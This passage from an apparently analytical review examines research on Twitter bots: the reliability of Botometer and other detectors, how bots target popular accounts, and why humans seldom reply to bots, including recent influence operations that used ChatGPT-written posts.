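These results cast serious doubt on any estimate of how many bots there are, but they are less relevant to replies. The followers of German parties included many people who had posted once or had stopped posting, and such accounts rarely appear in data on interactions. In the other three samples, the program mislabelled at most 4% to 10% of humans, which is lower than the 15% that Varol and colleagues measured. The lists of bots were still nearly useless because there were so few real bots.

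Manual checks also have limits. Gallwitz and Kreil could not examine 11 vaccine accounts that had since disappeared, and Twitter may have suspended some of them for automation. They did not look for bots among the accounts that the program classified as human, although they found that it missed 61% of the bots in a public collection of openly automated accounts. A bot that convincingly imitates a person would also pass their inspection. They have strong evidence that most of the accounts labelled as bots were people, but this doesn't show that malicious social bots are a myth.

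Their theoretical objection is that choosing a threshold for labeling accounts as bots requires assuming how common bots are. If a profile is four times as common among bots as among humans, and half of all accounts are bots, an account with that profile has an 80% chance of being a bot. If only 15% of accounts are bots, the chance is 41%, and the best guess is "human". A count of the accounts labeled as bots therefore partly reflects the assumed share. This undermines estimates of the number of bots more than comparisons between retweets and replies, which use the same labels for both.

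Botometer's developers have answered some of the criticism. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, the developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked the 27 politicians whom the program had mislabelled and found one who automatically copied posts from Facebook. Most of the others had hardly been active. The developers' website already warned users against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, which is what most studies of interactions do. The developers also released a fourth version of Botometer, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser consider better, though they say it still lacks adequate training data for languages other than English.

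*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* puts the AUC of the fourth version at 0.99. Such a figure is not very reassuring, because Hays and colleagues found that a single yes/no question could sort a widely used collection of about 14,000 bots and humans with 98% accuracy. The same collection supplied nearly half of the Italian study's training data. Two questions each worked on their own, and Fast Company Middle East describes them as whether an account had ever posted the word "earthquake" and whether it had liked more than 16 posts.

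The first question works only because of how researchers had gathered the data. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account asked people who mentioned an earthquake for more information. The second question may help explain the Italian result. The number of likes was one of the ten features, and a newspaper account that posts headlines all day but never likes anything would look like a bot by that rule. This is only a guess, because the Italian study does not report how much weight its classifier gave to likes.

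Hays and colleagues then tested a program on each of ten datasets after training it on the other nine. On six of the ten, the average of its accuracy on bots and its accuracy on humans was between 52% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%. It did best on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a new election.

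### Detecting bots that use language models

Some older clues are less useful now that bots can use large language models to write varied and relevant posts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE-Bot* that leading detectors perform noticeably worse on such accounts. Their system combines evidence from the profile, the wording of the posts and the pattern of activity.

To check the pattern of activity, the system writes each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string as if it were a computer file. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one, and repetition suggests a program following a fixed routine. To check the wording, the system uses two existing tools that estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each post. Wang and colleagues treat these estimates as hints, not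 proof, because bots can evade the tools. The tools could also flag people who use a language model to polish their posts.

The system reached an accuracy of 98.5% on one dataset and 97.5% on the other. If it did as well in practice, with an error rate of 2% in both directions, a true reply share of 3% would appear as 4.9% instead of 17%. But the second dataset comes from a simulation. The first takes its human accounts from older collections, three of which Hays and colleagues had examined, while its bots are more recent, so the system may have learned partly to tell new accounts from old ones.

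Language-model bots don't affect the counts from 2016 to 2020, but they matter for any attempt to repeat those counts. If an older detector mistakes these bots for people, replies to them will count as replies to humans, and people will seem to avoid bots more than they do.

### Which findings survive

The difference between retweets and replies is the finding least likely to result from labelling mistakes. In the year-long midterm data, accounts labelled as bots received 34% of human retweets but only about 12% of human replies. Both figures use the same labels, so a uniform error rate can't explain the gap. Mislabelling could still explain it if the program wrongly labelled many accounts that people like to share but seldom answer, such as news services. In Italy, however, the hubs labelled as bots were mainly news media and politicians, and the bots there got about the same share of retweets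 as of replies. That is some evidence against this explanation, though party leaders probably attract more replies than news services do.

The accounts whose posts people shared but did not reply to are less certain to have been automated. Many may have belonged to people who posted and retweeted all day, whom detectors often mistake for bots. If so, some of the apparent reluctance to reply to bots is a reluctance to reply to very active human strangers.

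In Catalonia, accounts labelled as bots sent 90% of their interactions to humans. The finding that bots there direct most of their activity at humans is fairly robust to labelling mistakes. Even if half of the interactions attributed to bots had come from mislabelled people, and those people had sent 96% of theirs to humans as other people there did, the real bots would still have sent about 85% of theirs to humans.

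Comparisons between groups are much more sensitive to these mistakes. In the midterm data, conservatives sent a larger share of their replies to supposed bots than liberals did, but the gap of 11 points is small enough that it could come from a higher false-positive rate among the accounts conservatives answer. Some accounts in Botometer's training data were labeled bots because they joined "follow trains", in which activists follow each other to gain followers quickly, so the program may mistake committed partisans for bots. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people who label accounts by hand more readily call someone a bot if they disagree with them.

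The Spanish estimate, in which people replied to bots about as often as to anyone else, relies on a program that did badly with German accounts and may have done badly with Spanish ones. The Italian figures are not evidence that people readily talk to bots that pose as humans.

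## Which users bots target

A bot with few followers can still reach a large audience if someone well known shares its posts. Its operator can try to encourage this by having the bot mention a popular account in a post with a link, which notifies that account. Several studies have found that bots address popular accounts more than obscure ones. Many researchers describe this as a strategy, but popular accounts attract attention from everyone, so the pattern alone doesn't show what the operators intended.

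### Early cases

Filippo Menczer, who helped develop Botometer, describes a case from 2010 in BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Bots Are Trying To Influence You*. A political operative ran a website and ten bots. The bots posted links to fake articles and mentioned influential users so that those users would spread the articles. Twitter automatically removed some bots because of the links they posted, so the operators added random characters to the links to avoid detection.

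In January 2010, four days before a Senate election in Massachusetts, an anonymous source posted a burst of attacks on the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. According to Science News, the burst lasted 138 minutes, and its claims eventually reached tens of thousands of people. The review *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) reports that simple bots posted thousands of links to fake news sites during the midterm elections later that year.

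*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) describes an account that mentioned @realDonaldTrump in 19 posts, all linking to the same false report that illegal immigrants had cast three million votes in the 2016 presidential election. Twitter users shared the report, an Infowars article of 14 November 2016, more than 18,000 times, according to the study's 2017 preprint. Twitter later suspended the account. Its operator is unlikely to have picked the recipient by accident, but this is a single account.

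### The followers of mentioned users

To see whether such behaviour was common, Shao and colleagues combined lists from news organisations, fact-checkers and other experts to identify 120 low-credibility sources, websites that routinely publish false or misleading stories. From mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017, they collected 389,569 articles from these sites and all 13.6 million public Twitter posts that linked to them. They checked two samples of 50 articles by hand and could confirm fewer than 15% of them. The list included satirical sites such as The Onion, because some readers mistake viral satire for real news.

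Researchers examined posts that linked to the 1,000 most widely shared stories and mentioned or replied to another user. They sorted the accounts behind these posts into three groups by Botometer score and compared how many followers the mentioned users had. All three groups tended to mention popular users, but the accounts with the highest bot scores mentioned users with more followers, by both average and median.

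The study left out mentions of the form "via @username", which credit a source. It repeated the test with the 65 sites that at least three organisations had listed, and the result was similar. In that sample, such credits made up 13,817 of the 33,112 mentions and replies, so leaving them out was important.

The comparison is better than a simple count of whom bots address because it includes less bot-like accounts that shared the same stories, so humans' general habit of mentioning celebrities can't explain the difference. However, humans also mention their friends, most of whom have few followers. A bot has no friends, so the people it mentions will be more popular on average even if its operator isn't trying to recruit popular users.

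The bot scores create two further problems. Botometer's features include the accounts that each user interacts with, so the scores partly depend on the behaviour being studied. The group with the highest scores may also have consisted mostly of humans. In a random sample of accounts that had shared low-credibility stories, only 6% scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for a bot. If the three groups were of similar size and their accounts resembled that sample, most of the top group scored below the threshold.

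When they present the result, Shao and colleagues call recruitment "a possible explanation". In their discussion, though, they list targeting influential users among the "manipulation strategies" they uncovered, and *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* repeats this without the caveat. The data support the cautious version, because they show whom the more bot-like accounts mentioned but not why.

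The researchers also looked for geographical targeting and did not find it. They suspected that bots might claim to live in closely contested states to pass as local voters, so they examined 793,909 posts from August to October 2016 by likely bots that gave a US state as their location. More of these posts than expected seemed to come from Montana, Maine and Wisconsin, but overall, bot activity was slightly higher in states where one candidate had a safe lead than in contested ones (a rank correlation of 0.29).

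### Hubs in the Catalan referendum

Stella and colleagues counted how many interactions each human in the core of the Catalan discussion received from bots and how many from other humans. They then used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure whether the two counts rose together.

Kendall's tau compares every possible pair of accounts. A pair agrees if the account with more interactions from humans also has more from bots, and disagrees if it has fewer. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is 1 when ranking accounts by human interactions and by bot interactions gives the same order, and around 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. In Catalonia, tau was about 0.62. Leaving aside pairs with equal counts, this means that the account with more interactions from humans also had more from bots in about 81% of pairs.

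Stella and colleagues repeated the calculation on networks whose links they had shuffled at random, preserving the distribution of the number of links per account. The correlation disappeared, which they took as support for strategic targeting. This suggests that the correlation was not a coincidence. But if the shuffling had preserved each account's popularity, popular accounts would still have received more links from both groups, and some correlation would probably have remained. The shuffling seems to have removed the effect of ordinary popularity along with that of any strategy, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

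In the same data, humans also interacted mainly with the best-connected bots, and tau was even higher, about 0.75. This makes the strategic reading less convincing, because no one would conclude from the same pattern that humans were trying to recruit bots.

The core also leaves out ties without a retweet. A bot that named a politician in post after post but never retweeted them, as in the 2010 tactic, would not have counted. The bots in the core are therefore ones that retweeted other people's posts, not necessarily the ones that sent people links.

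The bots addressed hubs but were not hubs themselves. Humans were on average 1.8 times as central as bots, as measured by PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages. An account's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend there if they followed links at random but jumped to a random account 15% of the time. An account therefore ranks high if many others link to it, especially if those others rank high themselves. The average was 0.00081 for humans and 0.00046 for bots. These printed values must be too large, because shares of time have to add up to 1 and these would add up to more than 9 across the core. They are probably ten times too high, which would not affect the ratio.

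### Greek bots near politicians and news media

Shared words and timing can identify suspicious accounts without a bot score. In *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots*, Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020) searched 720 million posts by Greek-speaking users from 2016 to 2018 for accounts that repeatedly posted nearly the same text at nearly the same time. Two posts matched if they shared at least 70% of the distinct words used across both and appeared within the same ten-minute window. They found 1,850 likely bots.

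The researchers then divided Greek-speaking users into communities based on who followed, retweeted, liked, mentioned, replied to or quoted whom. To identify each community's interests, they counted how many of 639 well-known accounts it contained. In the follower network, 944 of the bots belonged to a community with 296 of the 356 political accounts and 148 of the 197 news accounts. Another 364 bots belonged to one with 42 of the 49 celebrities. Shevtsov and colleagues conclude that most of the bots targeted politicians and news media.

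That conclusion is too strong. Politicians and news media made up 87% of the well-known accounts, so almost any large community would have looked political. The researchers also counted only bots and well-known accounts in each community. If half of all Greek-speaking users belonged to the political community, bots were no more likely to belong to it than other users.

Many of the bots also had a commercial reason to follow news accounts. Shevtsov and colleagues suspect that most of the automated posts were meant to attract visitors, and thus advertising revenue, to websites that copied stories from real news media. A bot may therefore follow a newspaper closely to copy its headlines rather than to persuade its editors. Other bots promoted betting sites or used the names of Greek universities to attract students. The detection method could also mistake newspapers for bots if they regularly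 posted the same news agency headlines within minutes of each other.

Only 595 of the 1,414 accounts that Botometer could still check scored above the middle of its scale. Another 436 accounts had been deactivated or suspended, which is some evidence that the method did catch abusive accounts.

### Strategy or popularity

A simpler explanation for the Catalan correlation than strategy is that bots and humans both retweeted whatever was popular. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) provides evidence for this. It covers the Catalan referendum, which De Domenico had also studied in the earlier paper, and the French yellow vest protests of late 2018, which demanded economic justice. The researchers wanted to know why some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than their web audiences would suggest, and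 whether bots were responsible.

González-Bailón and De Domenico found that bots did not concentrate on particular outlets beyond what the outlets' general popularity would predict. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but they also had more humans retweeting them, and for most outlets the humans outnumbered the bots. When the researchers divided the number of bots by the number of all retweeting accounts, the association between bots and doing better on Twitter disappeared.

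Bots can end up targeting famous people without their operators choosing them. A bot that retweets posts with a certain hashtag, or whatever is trending, will mostly retweet popular accounts, because Twitter shows their posts most prominently.

Retweets, which made up most of the bots' interactions with humans in Catalonia, are also weak evidence of recruitment. When a bot retweets a celebrity, it passes the celebrity's post on to the bot's followers. The celebrity may notice the bot's name but receives nothing new to share. To recruit someone, the operator has to send them something in a mention or reply.

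Accounts sometimes retweet a user to make that user popular, and sometimes because the user is already popular. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) offers a way to distinguish the two. For each account that a coordinated group often retweeted, it calculated what share of the account's retweets came from the group. Some accounts depended heavily on these groups, while others, such as the American commentator Jackson Hinkle, received many retweets from a wider audience. Coordinated accounts can belong to people, so these results aren't only about bots. The same calculation for Catalonia would show whether bots made any of the hubs popular or retweeted hubs that were already popular.

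Humans also often mention prominent accounts. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) lists the 50 most influential accounts in a network of mentions about Covid-19 and the 50 most influential in a network of retweets. Verified politicians, news media and government accounts were more common in the mention list, while likely bots were more common in the retweet list.

Influence operations, in which a government or other organisation runs many deceptive accounts at once, provide better evidence of deliberate targeting. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which such accounts replied to the same person together. The accounts mainly targeted journalists, news media, state officials and other politicians. Coordinated accounts are much less likely than a single bot to have chosen their target by accident. But many accounts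 in influence operations are trolls run by people, so these attacks reveal more about the operators' methods than about automation.

Operators also target users for purposes other than recruitment. Pote and colleagues describe attempts to support or harass the targets, or to influence them or their followers. In *Reply All*, Serrato and Schafer (2020) found that a network supporting the Chinese Communist Party used replies to spread the party's views and attack its critics. An operator who wants to intimidate a journalist doesn't need the journalist to retweet anything. Researchers can't infer the motive from a target's follower count, but they often could from the wording of the posts.

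### Whether the targets respond

None of these studies shows that the people whom bots mentioned saw the posts, answered them or passed them on. Shao and colleagues say the operators hoped influential users would share the stories, but do not report how often they did. Their data included every public post that linked to the stories, so researchers could partly test the effect of mentions by checking whether users were more likely to share a story after a bot mentioned them than similar users whom no bot mentioned. The comparison would need care, because operators would probably choose people who already liked such stories.

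González-Bailón and De Domenico came closest to testing whether bots get others to engage with them, by measuring how often accounts returned a retweet or a mention. Accounts seldom did so in either the French or the Catalan discussion, and the few that did were mostly humans interacting with each other. The researchers conclude that if the bots were trying to attract engagement, it didn't work.

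That is probably right for most bots, but the measure has limits. The data contain only posts with certain hashtags, so any reply without one would be missing. Famous people also don't answer most messages from human strangers. A bot operator who sends links to a hundred celebrities needs only one to share the story, and that one share would barely change an average.

Linvill and Warren (2023) mention in *Paths to Influence* that Morey, an American basketball executive, apologised for a tweet after attacks on him that they link to China. They do not show that the attacking accounts were automated, or that he apologised because of them.

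Targeting a user may work even if that user never replies. A bot's reply to a senator may reach people who read the senator's posts, and they may be the operator's intended audience. Naming a famous person can also make a post seem more important to the bot's own followers. Counting the target's replies would miss these effects.

### Bots compared with verified accounts

González-Bailón and De Domenico compared how much attention bots and verified accounts received. At the time, Twitter gave a blue badge to accounts it recognised as authentic and of public interest. Their data covered about 880,000 accounts in the French discussion and 630,000 in the Catalan one. They called an account a bot if it behaved like one and had no badge, which applied to about four in ten accounts. Under 1% behaved like bots but had a badge, and these were mostly news organisations, journalists and public figures.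 They treated the remaining accounts as human.

To find out how many retweets each group would receive by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the group labels among the accounts. Verified accounts received far more retweets than expected by chance, and humans received fewer. Verified accounts were still much more central after the researchers controlled for how many followers each account had, how many accounts it followed and how much it retweeted. Bots were only slightly more central than humans.

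In the earlier Catalan study, by contrast, humans were 1.8 times as central as bots. The two studies used different measures and different parts of the network, but their treatment of verified accounts probably also helps explain the difference. The earlier study followed a method that counted every verified account as human, so newspapers and party leaders raised the humans' average. The later study put many of those accounts in a separate category, and the remaining humans had no advantage over bots. The humans who outranked bots in the earlier study may therefore have been mainly a small group of public figures.

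Verified accounts were prominent individually but few, and together they received only a small part of all retweets. Bots wrote more posts in total and interacted with more people. González-Bailón and De Domenico point out that some groups of users may therefore have seen a lot of material from bots despite the prominence of the news media. But four in ten is a very high estimate of the share of bots. If many of those accounts belonged to active people, users saw fewer posts from real bots.

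*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* found a similar result in Covid-19 posts from one week in May 2021, when the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was in the news. Of the 30 most retweeted accounts, 22 were verified. None of the 30 accounts that retweeted others most often were verified, and several of them had "bot" in their names.

The same study nevertheless concludes that bots had a large indirect influence as bridges between other users. It bases this on betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest chains of retweets between other accounts pass through a given account. Of the 30 accounts with the highest values, 29 had a bot score, and 19 of those were suspected bots. But because Twitter's data omit intermediate retweeters, an account can appear to be a bridge even if no message passed through it. It only needs to have written a post that somebody shared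 and to have shared an unrelated post by somebody else. The values were also tiny, with a maximum of about 440 in a network of 100,000 accounts, which has billions of possible pairs.

Bots may have been more central in Iran. In posts about the 2021 presidential election, the 1% of accounts with the most retweets had average automation scores of 0.81 in one political camp and 0.78 in the other, according to *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*. These accounts may include public figures mislabelled as bots, as the Italian hubs did. However, more than 7% of the users in each camp had disappeared from Twitter two weeks after the election, which suggests some manipulation.

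The influence of coordinated accounts also seems to vary between campaigns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) found that these accounts had little influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election, but that in several state-backed operations they had at least as much influence as accounts chosen for their central position in the network.

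## Why humans rarely reply to bots

People might rarely reply to bots because they never see the bots' posts, replying takes effort, the bots of the 2010s could not hold a conversation, or people recognise or suspect them. Replies to bots might also look rarer than they are because the data attribute some of them to someone else. Several of these reasons should also make people retweet bots less. But in the year-long midterm data, humans retweeted bots nearly in proportion to the bots' output and replied to them only about a third as often as expected from that output.

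If N people see a post, and each replies with probability p and retweets with probability q, the post receives about N × p replies and N × q retweets. The ratio of replies to retweets is therefore about p/q, whatever the size of the audience. By the counts of Luceri and colleagues, humans sent each other about one reply for every 8 retweets, but sent bots only one for every 29, or one for every 20 if their 12% refers to all replies and not only to those by humans. Either way, p/q was two to four times lower for bots, so an explanation of the difference has to identify something that reduces p by a larger factor than q.

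### Few people see the posts

A bot without human followers has few human readers unless someone shares its posts or Twitter recommends them. Varol and colleagues found that most followers of bots were other bots. A bot that Twitter suspends after a few posts also has little time to find an audience.

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the posts blamed AI for straining the electricity grid and raising household bills, and some included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or the reach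 of the posts.

*X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026) retells findings that Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, gave to Business Insider. To find the posts, Linvill searched Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's own screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Most contained links, several of them to local news about an auction held by the electricity grid operator PJM.

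At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. X suspended each one after two or three posts, probably too early for it to gain any followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. X's announcement about the network, by contrast, had 3.2 million views by the time Stan wrote about it.

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), published in June, had already described what looks like part of the same network. OpenAI traced the posts to people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and make images, then posed as Americans and posted the results on X under the same hashtag. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. It gave this campaign and a related one scores of 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence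 operation spreads. According to CyberScoop, those scores mean that the intended audience did not meaningfully engage with the posts.

The case is good evidence about the accounts Linvill found, but they make up only about 30% of the 200 that X mentioned. The others may have used different hashtags and lasted longer. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta complains that X also did not explain what the remaining 199,800 accounts did. DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, was not surprised by Linvill's finding, because most Chinese operations of the past seven years had also attracted little engagement. She adds that China did not create the opposition to data centres. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August 2026 in which 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area.

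DiResta also gives figures for six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. Of their 705,864 posts, 84% had no likes, although the most successful post drew more than 31,000 engagements. The audience outside the networks may have been even smaller than these figures suggest, because accounts in such networks often like each other's posts. But many posts by ordinary people also get no likes, and DiResta gives no comparable figure for them.

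We can learn little from these networks about the bots in the older counts. Luceri and colleagues downloaded their data in December 2019, when posts by suspended accounts were no longer available, so the bots they counted had still not been suspended a year after the election. About a third of them, some 60,000, had joined the discussion by mid-February 2018 and stayed active throughout the year. Early suspension can hardly explain why people didn't reply to these bots.

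Those bots were also well connected. Luceri and colleagues took the network of retweets and repeatedly removed every account with fewer than k links, until each remaining account had at least k links to others that remained. As they raised k, the share of bots that posted more than once a day grew. This may partly reflect the bots' own activity, because an account that retweets hundreds of others has many links even if nobody retweets it. *#DebateNight* (2018) studied 1.5 million users who discussed the first presidential debate of 2016. Accounts labelled as bots started more chains of retweets than humans and were 2.5 times as influential. The study reports that its detector often mistook organisations for bots, so some of that influence probably belonged to newspapers and campaigns.

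Many bots get no response of any kind because few people see their posts. Detectors that treat a lack of attention as a sign of automation make this seem more common than it is. But a small audience would reduce retweets as well as replies, so it doesn't explain why people retweeted the midterm bots' posts without replying to them.

### How the data credit replies

If a bot retweets a senator's post and someone who sees the retweet replies, the reply goes to the senator, so the data show a reply to a human. They don't show that the bot brought the post to that person's attention. The bot also gets no replies to most of what it puts in people's timelines.

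Bots receive fewer replies partly because they retweet more than humans do, and people can't reply directly to a retweet. In the midterm data, retweets made up 81% of the bots' activity and 74% of the humans'. Out of every 100 posts, including retweets, people could directly answer about 19 from bots and 26 from humans. Even if people had been equally willing to answer both, bots would have received about a quarter fewer replies per post.

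That matters for studies that compare replies with all posts, such as the Catalan one, but it doesn't explain the midterm result, which compares replies with original posts alone. Twitter's data also credit retweets to the original author, so this way of recording interactions hides the bots' role in both replies and retweets and barely changes the ratio between them.

Comparing newer and older bots in the midterm data would provide a further check. Original posts made up 25% of the output of bots that joined in the weeks around the election, against 13% for bots that had been there since the start of the year. Replies made up 5% and 4%. If the shortage of replies were mainly due to how they are credited in the data, the newer bots should have received nearly twice as many replies per post, counting posts of every kind, but Luceri and colleagues do not report replies to the two groups separately.

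### The effort of writing a reply

Replying takes more thought than retweeting, which takes only a tap. Humans in the midterm data made about ten retweets for every reply, which suggests that this difference in effort matters. Varol and colleagues also mention that retweeting takes little effort, but only to explain why a detector can mistake very active people, who retweet a lot, for bots.

But replying to a human takes as much effort as replying to a bot, so effort can explain the shortage of replies to bots only if people have less reason to make that effort for a bot. This might be true for at least two reasons.

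One possible reason is that hardly anyone would see a reply to an obscure bot in most of the years that the bot studies cover, while a retweet went to all of the sender's followers. Someone who wanted to be read therefore had a reason to retweet an obscure bot's post but gained almost nothing by answering it. This would lower p without changing q, which an explanation must do to fit the midterm data. Because a retweet was more public than a reply, this also contradicts the common idea that people hold back from replying because replies are public.

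The other reason humans rarely reply to bots is the lack of friendship between them. People often reply to those they know and expect to hear from again, but they don't need such a relationship to retweet.

Both reasons apply equally to an obscure human stranger. To find out whether people avoid bots in particular, researchers would have to compare replies to bots with replies to human strangers who have equally few followers. Luceri and colleagues compared bots with all humans, including friends and celebrities, so their counts can't answer this question.

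### Bots that could not hold a conversation

Varol and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated bots retweeted humans without mentioning them because the bots "might be unable to engage in meaningful exchanges with humans". Luceri and colleagues suspected something similar about the midterm bots, but neither team read the conversations to check.

Studies may have undercounted human replies to bots because they misclassified some bots as human. *Social Bots* (2017) argues that the cheapest way to run a bot at the time was to automate actions such as following and retweeting, and to have people write the posts and converse with humans. The paper also reports that detection programs could not reliably tell a network of such hybrid accounts, run for the study, from ordinary users. If hybrid accounts were common, the accounts best able to hold a conversation were also the most likely to pass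 as human. Studies would then have counted replies to them as replies to humans, and the accounts labelled as bots would have been the ones that never answered.

Bots that are poor conversation partners can receive fewer replies because their conversations end sooner. This doesn't directly explain why people fail to reply in the first place, since they usually discover that a partner is poor only after they have written something. Suppose that people are equally willing to answer a post by a bot and one by a human, that each reply in an exchange between humans is answered half the time, and that bots never answer. An exchange with a human then contains two replies on average, and an exchange with a bot contains one. If bots wrote 37% of the original posts, they would receive 23% of human replies, even though nobody had avoided them.

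The rate of one half is invented, but the example shows that bots not replying could explain much of the difference between 37% and the measured 12%. It would not affect retweets, because nobody expects an answer to those. Researchers could test this explanation by counting only the first reply each person wrote in an exchange.

There is also some evidence about how bots react to what others post. In *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, Pozzana and Ferrara (2018) compared bots and humans over single sessions, which they defined as runs of posts without a break of an hour or more. They collected 16 million posts by 2 million accounts from the two weeks before the second round of the French presidential election in May 2017. They used Botometer to score about 380,000 accounts that had posted at least five times, labelled the 5% with the highest scores as bots and those scoring below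 0.4 as humans, and left out the rest. To compare sessions of similar length, they looked only at those with 20 to 25 posts, about 1,500 by bots and 13,000 by humans.

Over the first 20 posts of a session, humans retweeted more and more. The posts they wrote themselves got shorter, contained more mentions, and were more often replies. Bots showed no clear trend in any of these. They also retweeted, replied and mentioned others less than humans did throughout the session.

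Pozzana and Ferrara offer two hypotheses for why human behavior changes during a session, but test neither. People may tire and find it harder to compose something new, or they may see more posts as the session goes on and so have more to react to. Tiredness fits the shorter texts and the rise in retweets, but it fits the rise in replies only if replying is easier than thinking of a new post. If it is easier, effort is a weaker explanation for why humans rarely reply to bots. If the second hypothesis is right, humans respond to what they read, while most bots post much the same mix whatever happens around them.

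The lack of a trend within bot sessions is more convincing than bots' low level of replies. Botometer scores accounts partly on how often they reply to and mention others, so accounts that rarely do so may be more likely to get a high score. It does not use the order of posts within a session, so its scoring is less likely to explain the missing trend. However, there were far fewer bot sessions than human ones, so random variation was about three times as large for bots and could have hidden a weak trend.

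The session patterns also helped to detect bots. On a separate collection of accounts, a classifier that used each post's position in its session reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for one that did not. Both tests included posts used in training. When Pozzana and Ferrara tested the full classifiers only on posts held back from training, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86.

Pozzana and Ferrara measured how the bots behaved, not how people responded to them. Their results support the view that the bots of 2017 did not react as people do, but they don't show whether this is why people left them unanswered.

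If humans rarely replied mainly because bots were poor at conversation, replies should have become more common once operators could use large language models. There are no later counts comparable to those of 2016 to 2018 to test this. The accounts in the data-centre network posted fluent text from ChatGPT and got no engagement, but nobody saw them, so we can't tell whether people would have replied.

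In another report on misuse of its models, OpenAI describes a single batch of AI-written posts. Some received tens of thousands of views, while others received almost none. The company concludes that AI-generated content was probably not the decisive factor in how many views a post received. That suggests good writing does little to win an audience, though it might still help keep a conversation going.

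Language models also make replies harder to interpret. In an operation that OpenAI calls "Sneer Review", posts by the main account on X typically had around 10,000 views each, but the network itself had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on them. Anyone who repeats the older counts today will need to check whether humans wrote the replies before treating them as human interest in a bot.

### Recognition and suspicion

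People may also choose not to reply because they think the account is a bot. This should reduce retweets as well as replies, unless people consider it pointless to talk to a program but harmless to share its posts. Or they may retweet without looking at the author and check the profile only before replying. Either explanation would fit the midterm counts, but both are guesses.

Political agreement affects whether people recognise bots. According to a press release by the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues found that American participants tended to suspect accounts from the other political side of being bots, with Democrats distrusting Republican content and vice versa. Participants who used bot-detection software mostly did so to confirm an opinion they had already formed.

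The release overstates how general the effect was. In *You are a Bot!* (2023), the hypothesis failed for the main set of participants and held only for the more experienced Twitter users. Wischnewski and colleagues suspect that these users call people they disagree with "bots" as an insult. If so, people who call an account a bot do not always believe that software runs it.

Wischnewski and colleagues also studied willingness to engage in *I agree with you, bot!*. According to *You are a Bot!*, that study found that users were more willing to interact with bots that seemed more human, and generally with those that shared their politics. In the press release, Wischnewski concludes that a bot needs both qualities before people will interact with it, and that very few bots have them. She therefore thinks it unlikely that many users fall for bots in direct contact. In her view, bots mainly serve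 to repeat a topic until it seems to be trending.

That would explain why bots get few replies. But the experiment measured what people were willing to do, which may differ from what they do on Twitter. The preference for like-minded accounts may also explain the high number of retweets. People who agree with a bot's post can retweet it without adding anything, while those who disagree might want to argue but are more likely to dismiss the author as a bot.

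*Not our kind of crowd!*, which includes a survey of 452 Twitter users, also found that partisanship distorted how Americans imagined bots, how well they identified them, and whether they intended to interact with them.

In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 656 people to tell bots from humans on Twitter. Participants found conservative profiles harder to judge, and Republicans did worse than Democrats overall. Republicans more often mistook conservative bots for humans, while Democrats more often mistook conservative humans for bots.

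This may help explain a pattern in the midterm data. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to reply to a given post by a bot on their own side, though no more likely to retweet it. If Republicans more often mistook conservative bots for people, they would have had more reason to reply to them. But the difference could also come from mislabelled accounts, and the experiment did not measure replies.

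A larger problem for this explanation is that people are not very good at spotting bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) cites surveys and experiments that support this. Even the volunteers who labelled accounts for Varol and colleagues, spending about half a minute on each, agreed less about bot-like accounts than about human-like ones. Someone scrolling past a post on a phone spends far less time on it and usually sees only the name, picture and text.

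Elmas studied which accounts people suspected of being bots, using the records of Botometer, a public tool for checking accounts. He removed bulk queries by researchers and programs, which left about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 accounts from September 2020 to June 2023. He compared these accounts with a sample of others that were posting on Twitter at the time.

| | Checked accounts | Other accounts |
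|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| At most 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Username generated by Twitter, with a long number at the end | 9.6% | 8.8% |

People mostly checked established accounts with a fair number of followers. They paid little attention to automatically generated usernames, which many users regard as typical of bots. Activity seems to have mattered more, since checked accounts appeared in a 1% sample of Twitter posts on 23.9% of the days when someone first checked them, compared with 16.5% of other days. Users of the service who explained why they considered an account automated cited how often it posted, its political content, and signs of coordination with other accounts.

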